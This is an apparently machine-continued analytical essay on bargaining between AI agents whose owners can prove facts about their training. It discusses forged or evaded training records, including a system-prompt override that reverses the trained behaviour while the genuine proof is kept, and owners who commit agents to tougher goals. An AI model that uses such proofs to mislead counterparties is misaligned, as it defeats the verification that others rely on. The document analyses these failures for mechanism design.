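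If A raises its offer from 10 to 40, it loses 30 if B is soft, because a soft B would have accepted 10. It gains 30 if B is tough, because it keeps 60 instead of getting 30 from a conflict. The higher offer is therefore worthwhile once B is at least as likely to be tough as soft, which means odds of at least 1. The odds start at 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, so the evidence has to multiply them by at least 1.5.

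This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.9/0.3 = 3 for the useful record and 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 for the useless one. If 90% of tough agents hold the record, it can change A's offer only as long as no more than 60% of soft agents hold it too. With other costs, the condition becomes

P(record | tough) / P(record | soft) ≥ (c_soft − c_tough) / (c_A + c_tough) · P(soft) / P(tough)

where c_A, c_soft and c_tough are the costs of conflict. With the numbers above, the right-hand side is (30/30) · (0.6/0.4) = 1.5. If a conflict cost A only 5, it would be 3, and the useful record would only just be good enough. If 90% of agents were soft, it would be 9. The best forecasts in Chen and colleagues' multiple-choice benchmark multiplied the odds by about 2.3. Evidence that strong about toughness would be enough in this example, but it wouldn't convince an A that starts out nearly certain that B is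 soft.

Better evidence can lead to more conflict. Suppose that only 40% of agents are soft. Without any record, A offers everyone 40 and no one fights. Now suppose A can see the record, which 90% of tough agents and 30% of soft agents hold. An agent without it is probably soft, so A cuts its offer to such agents to 10. The 6 agents in 100 that are tough but have no record then fight. A's average payoff still rises from 60 to 66.6, so A would want to see the record, but the two sides' combined payoff falls.

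### When soft agents can get the record too

In the original example, having the record raises A's offer to a soft agent from 10 to 40, a gain of 30. Suppose any soft agent without a record can forge one, or obtain a real one, at a cost of k. If k is below 30 and A always offers holders 40, every soft agent will get the record. The likelihood ratio then falls to 0.9, and A stops offering more to holders. But if A never offers holders more, no soft agent will spend k to get the record, and it becomes informative again.

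The stable result lies in between. Soft agents obtain the record until 60% of them hold it, at which point A doesn't care which offer it makes. A offers holders 40 only some of the time, with probability k/30, so that buying a record just breaks even. The rate of conflict is then

4% + 36% · (1 − k/30)

The conflict rate is 36.4% if a record costs 3, 22% if it costs 15, and 7.6% if it costs 27. Soft agents stop buying forgeries only when a record costs 30 or more, and conflict then returns to 4%. At any lower cost, A averages 66, the same as with no record, and the soft agents have also spent money on forgeries.

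Proof-of-learning is meant to make forging a record cost at least as much as training. To deter forgery in bargaining, the cost has to exceed what the forged record earns across every negotiation in which its owner shows it. A forgery that costs 3,000 is a bad investment for a single negotiation, but spread over 1,000 negotiations it costs only 3 per negotiation.

An owner may not need to forge anything, even if the proof is perfectly sound. It can run the training that A rewards, keep the genuine record, and then tell the agent in its system prompt to accept any offer above 10. Fearon's condition on signals would lead us to expect this, because if a record is equally easy to produce for tough and soft agents, A can't use it to tell them apart for long.

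A would also find it hard to notice this. While it offers everyone 10, it learns each agent's type from the reply. Once it offers holders 40, they all accept, and A can no longer tell how many are soft. To keep its estimate up to date, A would have to keep offering some holders 10. Each such test lowers its average payoff from 60 to 50 and leads to conflict two times out of three.

### When a training fact can stand in for a behavioural one

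From this example it follows that A can use a proven training fact in place of a behavioural one if:

- the likelihood ratio is high enough for A's costs and starting beliefs;
- A has measured that ratio on agents like B's, recently enough that owners haven't since adapted to it;
- obtaining the record without the behaviour costs more than the better offers are worth;
- the proof covers the agent that actually negotiates, including any prompt that could reverse the effect of the training;
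- the agents that would benefit from being recognised are willing to show the record.

For some facts about B's behaviour, a deposit is a simpler alternative to proof of how B was trained. Suppose A fears that B will drop the deal for another worth 15 more to B. If B leaves more than 15 with a third party and forfeits it by breaking the deal, B would lose more than it gained by switching. This fails if B doesn't respond to money as its owner would, or if the third party can't establish who broke the deal. A deposit also doesn't help A find out the least that B will accept, since both types of B would keep a deal they had agreed to.

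### Why B might not show the record

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that people who can prove good news about themselves will often reveal everything. Suppose four sellers have goods worth 10, 20, 30 and 40, and buyers can't tell them apart, so they pay the average, 25. The seller with the best goods proves their quality and gets 40. The average of the rest falls to 20, so the seller with goods worth 30 proves it too. This continues until only the worst seller stays silent, and buyers can infer that the silent seller's goods are worth 10. Economists call this unravelling. *What the Seller Won’t Tell You* (2008) reviews such models, known as persuasion games, including what buyers should conclude when a seller withholds something.

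If unravelling worked in bargaining, A wouldn't have to demand training records, because every owner with a favourable record would show it and A would treat silence as bad news. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists several reasons unravelling can fail, with the papers that found them. One is that the other side may not know whether a silent party has any proof to show. In the example above, a few tough agents still end up in conflicts because nobody logged their training, so A can't distinguish them from soft agents.

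Sellers may also have to pay for proof. If proving quality costs each seller 6, those with goods worth 40 and 30 still do it. The seller with goods worth 20 would keep only 14 after proving it, but gets the average of 15 by staying silent along with the last seller, so the process stops there. A zero-knowledge proof of training would currently be extremely expensive.

Another obstacle is that A makes the offer. A tough B gets 40 from either a conflict or the better offer, so it gains nothing by showing its record. If showing the record reduces its payoff by even 1, a tough B won't show it, because that 1 is already lost when A makes its offer, and A has no reason to offer more than 40. Only soft agents would then have a motive to show the record, and A would learn to ignore it.

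*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations of this kind, in which the informed party is no better off when the other side knows everything. Typically, someone sets terms for an agent and, on learning the agent's type, offers it just enough to take part. Full unravelling is then not the only likely result. The range of possible outcomes is almost the same as if the informed party could commit beforehand to a rule about what to reveal. In some of these outcomes, that party does worse than if it had no evidence to show. Similarly, in the variant above with 40% soft agents, every B got 40 before the record existed, but most soft agents get 10 afterwards.

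A can solve the problem in the example by promising in advance to offer holders a little more than they need. If it offers 42 instead of 40, its average falls from 71.4 to about 70.3, still well above 66, and every holder has a reason to show a record as long as showing it costs less than 2. But the promise has to be binding, because A would rather offer 40 once it has seen the record.

### What else the record gives away

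According to Fearon, before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew much more than Russia about both armies and might have gained by convincing Russia that Japan was strong. But Russia had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

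DiGiovanni and Clifton model this with two countries. The first doesn't know whether the second's army is weak or strong, or which of two places is the second's weak point. A sneak attack would gain less at the right place than it would lose at the wrong one, so at even odds the first country wouldn't risk it. But inspectors sent to assess the army would also discover the weak point. The second country therefore refuses inspection even if its army is strong, and if the first thinks that army is probably weak, the result is a war that a credible inspection could have prevented.

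A full training record is much like that inspection. It can include the weights, which A could search for prompts that make the agent give in, and the past negotiations the agent trained on. Suppose A could use the record to take 15 from B, whether or not they reach a deal. A tough B will then hide the record, because it gets 40 from a conflict if it does and ends up with only 40 − 15 = 25 if it shows the record.

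A zero-knowledge proof could reveal only an agent's training objective, which helps if the useful fact can be separated from the ones that are dangerous to reveal. But the objective itself may give too much away. If A learns that the other agent was trained to "maximise the price, but never let the talks fail", A knows it can offer very little.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a different remedy, in which each side reveals its information only on certain conditions. Each player hands its part in the negotiation to a device, such as a computer program, which can take the other players' devices into account. The device follows a rule like this:

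1. If the other side's device is the agreed one, it reveals the private information and carries out the agreed plan, which excludes exploiting what the other side reveals.
2. Otherwise, it reveals nothing to that side and punishes it.

They prove that with such devices every efficient outcome is possible in equilibrium, provided that each player, knowing its own type, expects at least as much as it could secure under punishment. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The secrecy in the second rule is essential because the punishment may work only if its target doesn't know the punisher's weak point.

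A device that accepts only exact copies of itself would turn away many partners who mean to cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe programs that run one another to see what they would do. To avoid an endless loop, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. This makes it slightly exploitable. If the highest payoff in the game is u, a cheat can gain at most

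u · ((1 − ε)^(−2) − 1)

With u = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 2.

They call the scheme an idealized standard because today's institutions and AI systems aren't transparent enough for it. The other side must be sure that the code it reads controls the agent, and reading the code may itself expose the secrets. They suggest that copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it shouldn't. They also doubt that independently trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. A training record could show that a developer trained an agent for conditional disclosure, but whether the agent learned it is again a fact about its behaviour.

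### How proof rewards tougher agents

So far, B's toughness came from its owner's costs. An owner can also train an agent to be tougher than the owner is, and a proof of the objective makes this more profitable. Suppose that a soft owner, who gets only 10 from a conflict, proves beyond doubt that its agent refuses anything below 70. A gets 30 from either a conflict or a deal at 70, so it may as well offer 70, and the owner gains 60 from the commitment.

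If A believes with probability q that the agent will hold out, and otherwise expects it to accept 10, the owner can successfully demand at most 10 + 60 · q. That is 70 if A is certain, 64 at 90% and 40 at 50%, so a more convincing proof lets the owner demand more. A's owner can use proofs in the same way. If its agent insists on keeping 60 and B's agent insists on getting 60, they always end in conflict, and the owners get 30 and 10 when they could have had 50 each.

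Economists have studied the same problem with managers in place of AI agents. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that a player can gain from a commitment device, and gives an agent with irreversible instructions as an example. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models competing firms whose owners choose how to pay their managers. When the firms compete by deciding how much to produce, each owner pays the manager more for extra output than that output adds to profit.

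For example, take two firms that make the same good at $40 a unit and sell it at $100 minus $1 for every unit the two make in total. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units and earns $400. If one owner visibly trains its manager to act as though the cost were $25, that firm makes 30 units and earns $450, while its rival cuts back to 15 units and earns $225. If both owners do this as well as they can, each manager acts as though the cost were $28, and each firm makes 24 units and earns only $288.

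A tough agent isn't always an advantage, however. Fershtman and Judd find that when the firms compete on price, owners make their managers less aggressive, because a rival that expects a high price can raise its own. They conclude more generally that an owner will distort its agent's incentives when the agent competes with other owners' agents. B's proven objective may therefore be what its owner wanted A to see rather than what the owner itself wants.

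This depends on the other side seeing the incentives. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) concludes that a contract nobody else can observe does not work as a commitment if everyone knows both that some contract solves the usual problems between owner and agent and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. When these conditions fail, as Katz thinks they typically do, terms that the owner wrote only to motivate the agent or share risk can accidentally work as a commitment. Similarly, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) concluded that when preferences evolve over many generations, distorted preferences change the long-run outcome only if others can observe them.

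When a developer proves its training objective, that objective works like a public contract rather than a secret one, and the developer can gain by training an agent whose goals differ from the developer's own. It is unclear whether this makes bargaining worse overall, because uncertainty causes fewer conflicts but developers have more reason to train agents that start conflicts.

Even slight doubt about the evidence may matter a great deal. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other side sees the first move with even a little noise. In the example of the two firms, suppose the rival expects the first firm to make 30 units, and so makes 15. The first firm's best reply to 15 is 22.5, so its owner would secretly train its manager to make that many. The rival, still expecting 30, would dismiss any sign of the change as noise.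 By this reasoning, the only stable expectation is that each firm makes 20 units, as it would without commitment.

On this view, a proof based on spot checks might give an owner no power to commit. But the argument assumes that the rival blames every surprise on an error, which is plausible when one check in twenty goes wrong, but much less plausible for an exact replay or a zero-knowledge proof that fails once in 10^20 attempts.

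### When shared origin is the useful fact

In all these cases A uses the training record to guess how B will behave. If A and B are similar agents, their similarity can also give them a reason to cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies this in the prisoner's dilemma. In one version of the game, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

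Now let each player send a program that sees one number, the difference between the two programs plus some random noise, and cooperates if the number is below a threshold. The difference is simply the gap between the two thresholds, and the noise is anywhere from 0 to 1. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 in order to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so this player cooperates 80% of the time and the other 90%. Its average payoff is

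3 · 0.9 + 1 · 0.2 = 2.9

which is less than 3. Lowering the threshold makes the programs less similar, and the other program's reaction costs more than the extra defection brings in.

The paper proves that a signal of this kind can support every outcome that is better for each player than the worst the other could force on it. Even a signal with two values, "same" and "different", is enough. Some of these outcomes favor one player over the other. But in symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to both payoffs, and under a few natural conditions on how the difference is measured, the best equilibrium is unique and treats both players equally.

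Agents don't find such equilibria easily. Neural networks that started from random weights and learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

The paper suggests that agents might see that they came from the same code base. A training record could prove this more reliably than a comparison of behaviour, but proof of a common ancestor isn't enough. Suppose both owners start from the same open weights and one then fine-tunes its agent to defect. The agents still share an origin, so the signal hasn't changed. The paper proves that with a constant signal the only equilibria are those of the ordinary game, in which both defect. The proof must therefore cover everything that happened after the common starting point, so that it reveals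 any change an owner makes. If both agents are meant to be identical, comparing hashes of the finished weights reveals any difference between their weights.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) presents a related theory that scores the similarity between agents from 0 to 1. At 0, equilibrium has its usual meaning. As the score nears 1, the agents approach the best result they could get by all acting alike. In two of the paper's example games, full cooperation is the only equilibrium when the score is above 1/2 in one and 2/3 in the other. For language models, full similarity would require the same base model, quantization (the rounding of weights to save memory), surrounding software and prompt.

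Agents that bargain for different owners will rarely have the same prompt, and in the example of A and B they also have different roles, since only A makes an offer. The owners could bring the agents closer to full similarity by agreeing on one set of weights and one set of instructions for both roles, with each owner supplying only its own private figures. A training record would then cover the weights, but the owners would need attestation or something like it to show that both agents run on the agreed instructions.
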